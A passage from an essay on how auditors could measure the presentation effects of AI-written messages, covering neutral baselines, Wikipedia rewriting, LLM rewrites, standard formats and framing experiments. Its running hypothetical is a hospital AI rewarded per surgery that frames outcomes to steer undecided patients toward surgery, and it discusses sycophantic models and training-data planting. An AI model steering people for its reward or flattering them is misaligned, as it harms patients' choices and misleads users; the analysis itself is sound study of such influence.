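In one of their experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, others a die with five black sides and one white. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Suppose a listener can't see the die, thinks both kinds equally likely, and hears that it "came up black three out of six times". If the dice are fair, three of each colour is equally likely with either die, so the count itself doesn't indicate which one was rolled.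 But the speaker's choice to report blacks raises the probability that the die has only one black side from 50% to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had reported the whites instead, the probability would be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

Frames can also reveal the speaker's attitude. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate, and then describe its record to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to mention the team's successes when it was brilliant. A doctor who talks about survivors may likewise be giving patients a mild recommendation. McKenzie and colleagues asked people whether a patient should pay attention to a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick". Just over half thought that being influenced by the choice would be in the patient's interest.

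These inferences appear to cause at least some framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment about a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". Participants in one group rated the player more highly if they read "made". In a second group, those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates of how well a typical player shoots. A third group read the full record, with both made and missed shots, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They too rated the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made", although nobody had framed the player's record for them. The evidence is weaker for choices between a certain and a risky option, such as the disease problem, where McKenzie and colleagues say the role of leakage is not well established.

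If the 1982 patients made inferences like these, then part of the 0.17 presentation effect was a response to evidence. It would be odd to count this part as manipulation when an honest doctor's patients really do better than most. The hospital's AI system, however, gets a point for every surgery, so it would use the survival wording even for a surgeon with poor results. Patients who interpret that wording as they would a doctor's would draw a favourable conclusion without evidence for it.

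The system still passes the formal test with respect to the surgeon's results. If it always describes surgery by its survivors, then P(b | H) and P(b | not H) are both 1, and the wording leaks nothing about how good the surgeon is. (It may still leak what the system is rewarded for, to a reader who doesn't know.) The formal condition is about a speaker's habits, so no sentence can satisfy or violate it on its own. A message about Gaza that opens with the arguments for calling the war a genocide leaks the writer's opinion if the writer would have used a different order had they held the opposite view, but not if they always put the arguments for a claim first.

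But readers seldom know a speaker's habits, and they may keep making the usual inferences. Framing experiments assign people to frames at random, so the frames carry no information, yet participants still respond to them. An auditor therefore has to decide whether "reveals nothing" means that the wording carries no information or that readers infer nothing from it.

Research on policy defaults, such as registering people as organ donors unless they object, suggests that the stricter version, on which readers infer nothing, is hard to satisfy. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, reported in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, and concluded that defaults work partly because people take them as a sign of what policymakers favour. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a replication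 with 602 Americans, confirmed the main findings. People more willing to donate their organs were more likely to think enrolment should be the default, and other people inferred policymakers' views from the default those policymakers had set.

The replication added a condition in which the policymakers set no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes, and they saw having no default as closer to a default of not enrolling people than to a default of enrolling them. An auditor therefore can't assume readers will think that a message with no visible recommendation comes from someone with no opinion.

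### Giving readers the most accurate beliefs

A speaker's wording often leaks true information, and in those cases a wording that leaks nothing deprives the reader of useful evidence. In the dice example, a listener who guesses the die from the colour the speaker mentions will be right 73.5% of the time. If the speaker always reported the blacks, the listener could do no better than 50%. An auditor who wants readers to have accurate beliefs would choose the leaky description here, while one who wants no leakage would choose the fixed rule of always reporting the blacks.

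The conflict is smaller when the speaker can state the hidden information in the content. A hospital can say that fewer of its patients die than the national average, and readers then learn less from its choice between "survive" and "die". Consistent with this, McKenzie and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about basketball, and so presumably knew how well a typical player shoots, responded much less to the difference between "made" and "missed". But adding the comparison changes c, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to judge the message as the system sent it.

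To apply the accuracy standard, an auditor needs a list of questions to put to readers and a way of adding up their errors. A wording that scores well on one question may score badly on another, so the auditor's choice of questions, and of how much each one matters, can change the result. For example, "90 of 100 survive the operation" probably gives readers an accurate idea of the immediate danger, but it could leave them too hopeful about the long run, since only 34 of 100 surgical patients in the 1982 materials were still alive after five years.

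Accurate beliefs may also not be enough to determine a person's choice. Economists often assume that a rational person's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this assumption is unreasonable, because people's values are often too vague or conflicted for them to rank every pair of options.

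The lung cancer figures show how this can happen. For every 100 patients, choosing surgery over radiation leads to 10 more immediate deaths and 12 more five-year survivors. Suppose a patient thinks preventing one immediate death is worth somewhere between 1 and 1.5 additional five-year survivors, but has no more precise view. If it is worth 1, surgery is better, because 12 is more than 10, but if it is worth 1.5, radiation is better, because the 10 deaths then count for as much as 15 survivors. The patient understands the figures perfectly and still has no settled preference. If the survival wording leads this patient to choose surgery and the mortality wording leads to radiation, neither choice is a mistake.

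In such a case, both wordings can pass the accuracy standard even though Y, the share who choose surgery, differs between them. An auditor could avoid this problem by measuring what readers believe instead of what they choose, but would then miss some of the influence that people worry about most. A system that is rewarded for every surgery could steer all of the undecided patients toward surgery without giving any of them a false belief.

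On Gaza, the auditor would also need correct answers to compare readers' beliefs against. An auditor can check beliefs about what particular officials said or how international law defines genocide. But whether the war meets that definition is the question in dispute, so an auditor would have to take a side before scoring readers' verdicts. Even readers who agreed on all the facts and on the verdict might disagree about what their own governments should do.

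### Being acceptable to all sides

Stray himself proposes that an AI system answer a controversial question with the text of *maximum equal approval*, which an auditor can identify without deciding who is right. To find it, researchers show candidate answers to people on each side and ask whether each answer fairly represents their view, among others, not whether it is the answer they would have liked best. They choose the text that equal shares of each side approve of, with that share as high as possible. This is a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Since nobody can survey the public about every answer, Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say.

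The word "equal" needs some care. Suppose that three versions of a message about Gaza contain the same arguments and receive the following approval rates, which are invented:

| Version | People who call the war a genocide | People who deny that it is one |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with all the arguments for | 80% | 30% |
| Alternates between the two sides | 70% | 60% |
| Puts both sides' arguments vaguely | 45% | 45% |

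If approval has to be exactly equal, the vague version is the one to choose, although both groups feel better represented by the alternating one. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which favors the alternating version because at least 60% of each side accept it. It seems better to choose the text with the highest approval from whichever side approves of it least, since this rule never makes both sides worse off for the sake of equality.

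The winning text might still have little support. Psychologists have repeatedly found a *hostile media effect*, in which people on both sides of a heated issue see even balanced reporting as biased against them. Stray says that the most neutral text on Gaza might get only 20% approval from each side, in which case most people on each side would still think it treats them unfairly. He also wants people to be able to change their minds after seeing the best arguments on both sides, so a highly persuasive text can meet his standard.

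Stray thinks the winning text will usually be accurate too, as long as people on both sides care about accuracy, because they would reject a text that left out important evidence. His own example shows that errors could survive. He suggests that the answer listing both sides' arguments is probably the right default, but that answer ends with the claim that "genocide" is not a standard or universally accepted term in international law, when the Genocide Convention of 1948 defines it. Readers who checked only whether the answer included their own arguments could easily approve it without noticing the mistake.

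The harder problem is deciding which sides to include. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or that have consequences for many people, and he calls this judgement perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal. He thinks it may be practical to survey only three to five groups. Defending the round earth in every answer that mentions it would be tiresome, but a user who believes in a flat earth might reasonably expect that view to be addressed. Someone could also exploit the procedure by planting text in a model's training data to make a fringe position seem popular.

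The choice of groups matters because adding one can change which version wins. Suppose a third group thinks the argument over the word "genocide" distracts from the suffering of civilians, and 10% of its members approve of the alternating version and 40% of the vague one. The vague version's lowest approval in any group is now 40%, compared with 10% for the alternating version, so it replaces the alternating version as the baseline. The third group counts as much as each of the others, even if it is far smaller. A group could also deliberately get its way by approving only the text it likes best.

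The standard fits the surgery message less well, because people don't divide into parties over whether to use survival rates. If an auditor treated surgeons and radiotherapists as the two sides, both might accept the table that many of Macchi and Zulato's participants misread, since specialists know how to read cumulative death figures. The patients, who have to choose a treatment, would have had no say. Surveying them as well would help only if those who misread the table realised that they had.

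### One wording under several standards

An experiment on a seemingly harmless sentence shows how widely the standards for neutrality can differ. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 Americans a short report on research that had found no difference between girls and boys in mathematics. Participants read either that girls did as well as boys or that boys did as well as girls. They then had to say whether girls or boys were naturally more skilled at mathematics.

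Holmes and colleagues grouped participants by whether they cited the comparison as an influence on their answer. Among the 29% who did not, 77% chose boys after reading that girls did as well as boys, compared with 35% after reading that boys did as well as girls. Among those who cited it, the shares were 51% and 29%. Participants couldn't answer that girls and boys were equal, so the gap between the versions is more informative than any single percentage.

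"Girls do as well as boys" might well pass a test of approval, because participants in earlier research rated such sentences as fairly egalitarian. It does worse on accuracy, since it led more readers to a conclusion that the research in the report did not support. The wording also reveals the writer's beliefs, or at least readers treat it as if it did. In a separate task about two invented groups, participants had to match a journalist's wording to his or her private beliefs. On average, 76% of their answers were consistent with the journalist thinking the group named second was superior. Reversing the sentence would only make girls the standard instead. A sentence such as "girls and boys do equally well" avoids making either group the standard, but an auditor who only asked readers whether the original was fair might never have looked for an alternative.

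A surgery baseline can get equally mixed results. If the law required every hospital to report deaths in Macchi and Zulato's clearer format, the wording would leak nothing about a hospital, because no hospital would have chosen it. The evidence suggests that most patients would understand it. It would still change the minds of patients who had expected a different death rate, and surgeons might complain that it mentions only deaths. An auditor could defend this baseline as neutral because it leaks nothing and is easy to understand, but could not claim that it leaves patients unmoved or satisfies both specialties. An auditor who puts the specialists' approval first might choose a table that mentions survivors, and could then find a different presentation effect for the same message.

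## Plain wording and standard formats

A standard format is a presentation that a rule or convention fixes before anyone knows the content of a particular message. For example, a law that made every hospital report deaths in the same way would create one. Most messages have no standard format, so an auditor will probably first think of rewriting the message in plain wording, without its loaded terms, emphasis and tone.

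Suppose the hospital's AI system writes, "Good news! A remarkable 90 of 100 patients come through this operation." An editor could change this to "90 of 100 patients survive this operation", and an auditor could use that sentence as the baseline b to measure how much the cheerful words add. But the editor could also have written "10 of 100 patients die in this operation", which has no loaded terms either but leads fewer readers to choose surgery. Requiring plain wording therefore rules out some baselines but doesn't determine which of the rest to use. The requirement is more useful when a message's influence comes from a loaded word, provided that someone can reliably produce the plain version.

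### Rewriting by Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia's volunteers have been writing plain versions of sentences for more than twenty years. Their neutral point of view policy covers wording as well as how much space an article should give each published view. Under the policy, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts or facts as opinions, and prefer nonjudgmental language.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could follow this policy, and also measured what human editors do. They used pairs of sentences that other researchers had extracted from a crawl of 423,823 revisions. Each pair contains a sentence that an editor considered biased and the editor's replacement. The changes are modest. For example, one editor only deleted "unfortunately". In a sample of 200 replacements, editors removed an average of 2.4 words and added 1.4, not counting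 very common words such as "the".

Small edits like these are useful in an audit because, if b differs from s by one word, any difference in the average response must come from that word. But a plain version on Wikipedia is often only temporary wording in a continuing argument between editors. Over three years, editors of the article on clean coal technology rewrote 39 facts a total of 142 times. An auditor who took b from the article one month might get a different presentation effect with the next month's text.

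Editors also change content by accident. One sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, and a Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim. If the edited version were the baseline, the original would seem to undersell the clinic.

### Rewriting by language models

An auditor with thousands of messages to check can't ask a volunteer to rewrite each one, but could use a language model instead. The model has to detect the biased wording and remove it without changing anything else.

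Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium classify 300 sentences, half of them biased and half editors' neutral replacements. The best combination of model and instructions classified 64% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all models and instructions, the models labelled 63% of the biased sentences as biased, but also 47% of the neutral ones. At these error rates, if one sentence in ten were biased, a warning from the model would raise the probability that a sentence was biased only from 10% to about 13%, or 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.423).

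Giving the models the full text of Wikipedia's policy made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased, and Mistral-Medium called too few. All three models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

The rewriting experiment shows more about what can go wrong. GPT-4 received 200 biased sentences and removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' four, and added more words than it removed. Ashkinaze and colleagues also told it to change only what was necessary. With the simpler of their two prompting methods, this instruction raised the share of its removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that it made from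 77% to 67%.

A panel of 147 Americans nevertheless judged GPT-4's versions more neutral than the editors' about 70% of the time, and more fluent 61% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the model's improvements to grammar and style influenced the judgements of neutrality. In an audit, if b is better written than s as well as less loaded, then Y(c, s) − Y(c, b) includes the effect of the better writing, and the auditor can't tell how much of the difference came from the loaded words.

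Sometimes the model arguably followed the policy more faithfully than the editors did. For the herbal clinic, one of its versions used "claims to treat", which is more cautious than "can treat" but is also a different claim. A reader who trusted the clinic less after reading it would be responding to the new content.

### Whether rewriting preserves the writer's opinion

Newer models still change the opinion that a person's writing seems to express when they rewrite it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models social media posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts, and explicitly told them to preserve the original voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using classifiers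 trained on labelled human writing.

All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and every other topic in that set except atheism, where it made them less favourable. These shifts did not always match the models' own views. When asked directly, the models tended to speak well of atheism, but their edits made other people's posts about it more negative. An auditor therefore can't assume a model will rewrite posts on a topic fairly just because its stated opinions on that topic seem balanced.

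Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the shift with a simple formula. If x is the opinion in the original text, the edited text has the opinion

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν,

where m is between 0 and 1 and ν is what they call the model's *neutral point*. A text at ν comes back unchanged, and every other text moves towards it. (The real shifts they measured were less regular than this.)

Suppose an auditor used such a rewrite as the baseline, and readers' responses followed the opinion in the text. The presentation effect would be x − f(x), which equals (1 − m)(x − ν), so the auditor would be measuring how far a message is from the model's neutral point. With invented values of m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a message at 0.7, which clearly leans in favour, gets an effect of zero. A balanced message at 0.5 gets −0.04, and a strongly favourable one at 0.9 gets +0.04. The auditor would conclude that the balanced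 message was as slanted as the strongly favourable one.

This is a worst case in one respect, since Tsirtsis and colleagues asked for better posts rather than plainer ones. A model told to remove loaded terms might have a neutral point closer to the middle. But the auditor would first have to measure that point for each topic, and would need texts already known to be balanced to do so.

Models also have trouble with moderate positions. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument from one of five stances on a proposition, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and named its stance. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions. With GPT-5.4, the named stance matched the assigned one 99.6% of the time for strong agreement, 70% for neutral arguments, and only 15% for mild agreement.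 Mild stances were often read as strong ones. Asking the model to check its work and reason for longer raised the overall success rate from 59% to 78%.

Some of these errors come from the reading and some from the writing, so people might recognise more of the neutral arguments than the second copy did. Liu and colleagues compared the model with human readers on a single proposition, and the results suggest that both steps contribute. The practical danger for an auditor is that a rewrite drops a "might" or a "probably" because it can look like padding. Those words are part of the content, since they tell the reader how confident the writer is.

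It seems safer to have the model only propose deletions and let a person accept or reject each one. The auditor can then ask a separate group of readers whether the two versions make the same factual claims. Auditors can't do this for every message an AI system sends, but they could do it for a sample.

### When a loaded word carries content

A rule against judgmental language is hardest to apply to words like "cruel". Suppose an AI system summarises a prison inspector's report: "The guard was cruel to the prisoner. He gave him no water for a day." The obvious plain version is "The guard gave the prisoner no water for a day."

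The deleted word expressed disapproval, but it also told readers something about the guard's attitude. A guard who forgot about the prisoner, or who was following a doctor's orders before an operation, could also have given him no water for a day, and few people would call either of them cruel. Philosophers call words like this *thick terms*, because they describe and evaluate at the same time. To keep the description, an editor has to put it into other words. Imagine that an auditor tests three versions and asks readers whether the prison should dismiss the guard, with the following invented results:

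| Version | Share who would dismiss the guard |
|---|---|
| The guard was cruel to the prisoner. He gave him no water for a day. | 70% |
| The guard gave the prisoner no water for a day. | 40% |
| The guard gave the prisoner no water for a day. He knew the prisoner was suffering and did not care. | 62% |

The message has a presentation effect of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 when b is the short plain version, but only 0.08 when b is the longer version. The other 0.22 is the readers' response to learning about the guard's attitude.

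The auditor's conclusion should depend on the inspector's report. If the report contains good evidence that the guard didn't care, the longer version has the right content, and the message mostly informed its readers. If the report contains no such evidence, the system made an unsupported accusation, and the auditor should fail the message in the separate check on truth. An auditor who used the short version would record 0.30 in both cases and attribute all of it to wording.

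The longer version isn't a perfect substitute either, because "cruel" is vaguer. A guard can be cruel by enjoying someone's pain as well as by ignoring it. The auditor could ask readers of the original what they believe about the guard and write the longer version to match their answers. Even so, philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive part of a thick term can be fully separated from the evaluation. Those who think it can't would say that every version without the word leaves something out. And someone who thinks it is a fact that the guard acted wrongly might count even the remaining 0.08 as a response to content.

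One common solution is to attribute the judgement, as in "The inspector called the guard cruel." This fits Wikipedia's rule against stating opinions as facts, and it shows readers whose word it is. But a rewriter who reacts only to the word will change it anyway. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite". GPT-4 labelled this an opinion stated as a fact, although the sentence only reported the advertisement's claim. Saying instead that the advertisement "criticised" Obama would have hidden how harsh it was.

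### An AI model's ordinary voice

Instead of rewriting the message, an auditor could ask the same model the same question in its default configuration and use that answer as b. This takes little work, and it makes sense when the auditor wants to know what a particular company has added. If the hospital trained a general-purpose model to recommend surgery, comparing the trained model's messages with the original model's shows what the training did, as long as both give the same facts.

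Whether an AI's ordinary voice can serve as a neutral baseline is a different question. Developers publish rules for that voice. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, makes neutral terms the default on contested political questions and discourages Claude from volunteering its own opinions about them. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults.

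OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the change, OpenAI cut most of the detailed style rules and wants style to depend more on what users prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the cuts included guidance on kindness and curiosity, which he thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat as mere style. Hints from the context can still override the weakest rules, called guidelines. In the April 2025 version, for example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate thereby lifts the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025).

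If style follows the user, there is no single ordinary style to compare a message with. A frightened patient and a surgeon who ask about the same operation may get different wording, and both answers would count as the default. The published rules also describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and KIberblick quotes the company's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

The voice also changes over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that ChatGPT's default personality became more conversational in January 2026 and its tone "more measured and grounded" in February. In March, OpenAI reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a compilation of the company's announcements, includes an October 29 update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on free and low-cost plans. The main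 GPT-6 model for subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. Two people who asked ChatGPT the same question that day could therefore have received different ordinary voices, depending on their plans.

An auditor can deal with some of this by recording the model version, the date, the plan and the instructions. Influences the auditor can't see are harder to deal with. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows that outputs alone aren't enough to tell whether a slant comes from the model or from hidden instructions and other adjustments a company makes when it runs the model. If a company's hidden instructions favour its own products in every answer, the baseline contains that favouritism too.

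The ordinary voice can also influence people when nobody has slanted it towards a product. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real conflict of their own with a model that either tended to agree with them or did not. Those who talked to the agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. If flattery is part of the default, an auditor who compares one flattering answer with another won't detect its effect, and asking users which answer seems fairer may not help.

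Making a model warmer can also change the content of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to go along with users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of tone therefore can't compare answers from a warm model and a cool one, and has to change the tone of a single answer instead, which brings back the difficulties of rewriting.

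### Formats that nobody can choose for the occasion

A standard format avoids most of these difficulties because neither the sender nor the auditor chooses the wording. The best argument for it is that the sender can't pick the format after seeing which conclusion the facts support, so the format reveals nothing about the sender.

Drug statistics show how much a standard format can matter. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A seller can truthfully write that the drug halves the risk of a stroke and causes serious bleeding in only one extra patient in 100. A critic can write that it doubles the risk of serious bleeding and prevents a stroke in only one patient in 100. If a rule requires a table of cases per 1,000 patients, both must report that strokes fall from 20 to 10 and serious bleeds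 rise from 10 to 20. An auditor can use that table as b for either message.

One such format, the drug facts box, lists a drug's benefits and side effects in a short table. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, showed people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly more effective. Some saw the advertisements with the usual small print, and others saw the box in its place. Of those who saw the box, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others. In a second trial, 72% of those who saw the box could state how much a cholesterol drug lowered the risk of the condition it was meant to prevent, compared with 9% of those who saw the small print.

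These results favour the box on the standard of accurate beliefs, and they also show that it has large effects. With the box as b and Y as the share who choose the better drug, the usual advertisement has a presentation effect of 0.31 − 0.68 = −0.37. Part of that is an effect of content, because the box gave figures for the drugs' benefits, and the small print in drug advertisements often omits such figures. A standard format usually prescribes both what to report and how to report it. When a message leaves out some of the required content, an auditor has to remove those items from b or accept that the comparison includes their effect.

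### Who chooses the format

A rule that stops each speaker from choosing a format gives the choice to whoever writes the rule. In the lung cancer materials, surgery causes more deaths during treatment than radiation but leaves more patients alive after five years. Surgery would therefore look worse in every message if all hospitals had to report deaths during treatment, and better if they had to report five-year survival. Both rules would be fixed in advance and apply to everyone, but a group of surgeons or radiotherapists who knew this pattern could easily work out which one to lobby for.

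Plain tobacco packaging uses a standard format that its designers openly chose for its effect. Since December 2012, Australia has required all cigarettes to come in drab brown packs with the brand name in a uniform typeface. Researchers working for the government had shown smokers a range of colours, and the smokers found this one the least appealing. The government's 2016 review estimated that the new packs and the larger health warnings introduced at the same time had together lowered the share of Australians who smoke by 0.55 percentage points by September 2015.

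The brown pack would be a strange choice of neutral baseline, because its designers wanted it to put people off. Smokers can't learn from it how one brand differs from another, since every manufacturer has to use it, but that doesn't make it neutral about smoking. There may be excellent reasons to discourage smoking, but an auditor who used the brown pack as b to judge a plain white box would find that the white box made cigarettes more attractive, and that result would partly reflect a policy the auditor had never examined.

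Designers can also bias a format without making the bias obvious. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", which uses its AI model, Grok, to add three short pieces of context to a user's post. X publishes the instructions, which are the same for every post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used them to generate 1,170 claims about 78 posts on abortion, with equal numbers of pro-choice and pro-life posts. For the pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, while for the pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it.

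They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Most of the difference came from the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither form of bias was statistically significant, although with only 78 posts a smaller bias could have gone unnoticed. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and a reader could not easily have predicted which side it would help.

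An auditor can test a proposed baseline in the same way before adopting it. For a table of risks, the auditor would change the time horizon, the denominator and the row order one at a time, and check whether any change consistently helps one treatment. If the five-year horizon always favours surgery, the auditor at least knows that surgeons have a reason to want it, and can ask who chose it.

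## Showing both frames at once, averaging, or choosing at random

An auditor who has no good reason to prefer "90 of 100 survive" to "10 of 100 die" may decide to use both as the baseline. That could mean any of three procedures:

- The auditor writes one message that contains both frames, s₁ and s₂, and measures the response to it, Y(c, s₁ + s₂).
- The auditor measures the response to each frame separately and takes a weighted average, Σ p(s) Y(c, s). The sum runs over every presentation s on the auditor's list, and the weights p(s) add up to 1.
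- The auditor draws one frame B by lot, so that each s comes up with probability p(s), and uses the response to that frame alone, Y(c, B).

The equally weighted average of the 1982 figures (75% for the survival wording and 58% for the mortality wording) is 66.5%, so the presentation effect is 0.085 for the survival wording and −0.085 for the mortality wording. If the auditor picks the baseline by coin toss instead, the survival wording scores either 0 or 0.17, which averages 0.085 over many tosses. The two figures don't show how many people would choose surgery after reading a message that combines both wordings, so using that message as the baseline requires another experiment.

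### Whether both frames together produce a response midway between them

In *Evaluating framing effects*, Druckman argues for showing both frames at once. He gave one group the disease problem in terms of survival, another in terms of mortality, and a third in both formats. He proposed the third group's response as a baseline for judging how strongly each frame affects people's "unadulterated preferences". If the third group always responded midway between the other two, an auditor could skip testing the combined message and average the responses to the single frames.

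Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, tested 451 people waiting for jury duty at a Philadelphia courthouse. Participants saw the results of a hypothetical treatment as survival curves, mortality curves, or both. They answered questions about the graphs, then decided whether to have preventive surgery in three scenarios where its benefit varied. Those who saw only mortality curves understood the graphs less well than the other two groups and were significantly less likely to want surgery. People who saw both kinds of curve decided much like those who saw only survival curves.

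The comprehension scores may explain why the combined response was not midway. A reader who finds mortality curves confusing can use the survival curves to work out what they mean, so adding the clearer frame may remove most of the effect of the confusing one. Averaging the responses of people who saw only one frame doesn't do this, because those who saw only mortality curves remain confused.

Confusion is a less likely explanation for the results of Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*. They asked first-year medical students in China to choose between surgery and radiation, and analysed 404 responses. Half of 100 surgical patients survived the operation and 40 were alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients survived treatment but only 20 were alive after five years. The mortality version said that "10 of the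 50 survivors" of surgery died later, so readers had no cumulative figures to add up by mistake. Students answered on a scale from 1 (certain of radiation) to 6 (certain of surgery), with these average scores:

| Task | Survival only | Both | Mortality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

The midpoint between the mortality and survival scores was 2.46 for students choosing for themselves and about 2.79 for those advising a patient. Students who saw both frames scored 78% and 70% of the way from the mortality score to the survival score. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between these students and those who saw only survival rates. But with 63 to 75 students per group, the scores don't differ significantly from the midpoint either, so the experiment can't show whether seeing both frames has the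 same effect as seeing survival rates alone or an effect midway between the two frames. The article also contradicts itself about some of its statistics, for example on whether framing interacted with the students' task.

Larger experiments have compared more than two descriptions. In Geneva, about 1,400 doctors and 1,121 recently discharged patients judged an imaginary trial of a new drug that caused more digestive side effects than the old one. Some read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, some that 4% died on the new drug and 6% on the old one, and some only that the new drug cut deaths by a third. A further group read all three descriptions, and the researchers measured bias in the other groups against this "fully informed" group.

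In *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases* (2008), Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues asked 1,169 people in Odense, Denmark, whether they would take a drug to prevent heart attacks. Each person first read one of four descriptions. In one version of the scenario, people read that the drug lowered the risk by 5 percentage points, that it lowered the risk by a third, that it prevented one heart attack for every 20 people treated, or that it gave people an average of eight more months without one. Everyone then saw all four descriptions with a picture and decided again.

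In *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,528 people through a Norwegian television programme. Participants imagined being a 40-year-old man with high blood pressure and deciding whether to take medication that would lower his ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from 70 in 1,000 to 56 in 1,000. Some read these figures, some read that the number escaping disease would rise from 930 to 944, and some read the number of cases per year. Others read no figures and are not in the table below. Later, all participants saw all three descriptions and further information about high blood pressure, and decided again.

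The table shows the share of people who rated the new drug as better (Geneva) or who would take the drug (the other two experiments).

| Participants | Each description alone | Average with equal weights | All descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva doctors | 51.8%, 68.3%, 93.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Geneva patients | 51.7%, 66.8%, 89.3% | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| Odense residents | 56%, 67%, 67%, 73% | 66% | 66% |
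| Norwegian viewers | 55.9%, 62.8%, 66.4% | 61.7% | 44.9% |

In Geneva and Odense the combined response was close to the average. In Norway it was lower than the response to any single description.

The agreement in Odense is weaker evidence than it looks. About 91% of participants gave the same answer both times, and if everyone had, the last two columns would have matched exactly, whatever people thought of the combined message. Still, the groups moved closer together. Agreement rose from 56% to 64% among people who had first read about the extra months, and fell from 73% to 67% among those who had first read about the relative reduction.

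The Geneva experiment avoids this problem because different people read the single and the combined descriptions. However, someone who reads only that a drug cuts deaths by a third doesn't learn how many patients would have died without it. The combined description included that number, so part of the difference between 93.8% and 69.8% among the doctors comes from the extra information.

### What the combined message adds

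The Norwegian result could change an auditor's verdict. If the combined response of 44.9% is the baseline, the presentation effect is 0.11 for the description in terms of people escaping disease and about 0.22 for the ten-year disease figures, so both seem to push people towards medication. If the average is the baseline, the effects are −0.06 and 0.05, so the two descriptions seem to push people in opposite directions.

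Carling and colleagues assume that the later decision better reflects people's values, because people made it with more information. That may be so, but the extra information alone could have lowered the share, as could deciding a second time. An auditor who wanted to use the combined message would have to remove the extra facts and show it to people who had not already seen either frame.

The experiment also allows a rough check of the assumption about values. Before reading any figures, participants rated how much they wanted to avoid disease, side effects and the inconvenience of daily pills. Carling and colleagues combined these ratings into a score that was higher for people who cared more about avoiding disease than about the drawbacks of treatment. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of this score raised the predicted share choosing medication by 22 points among people who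 read the ten-year disease figures, and by 18 points among those who read about people escaping disease. In the later decision, after participants had seen everything, it raised the share by only 13 points, so their choices did not follow their stated values more closely. A closer link wouldn't necessarily have been better, since the ratings were crude and people may have revised their values as they learned more.

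The information people read first also continued to affect their choices. After everyone had seen the same information, 39.7% of those who had started with the number escaping disease chose medication, compared with 48.9% of those who had started with yearly figures. Differences this large between the three groups would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Carling and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to change a decision they have already made. Whatever the cause, showing readers the missing frame afterwards doesn't put them in the same position as someone who saw both frames together.

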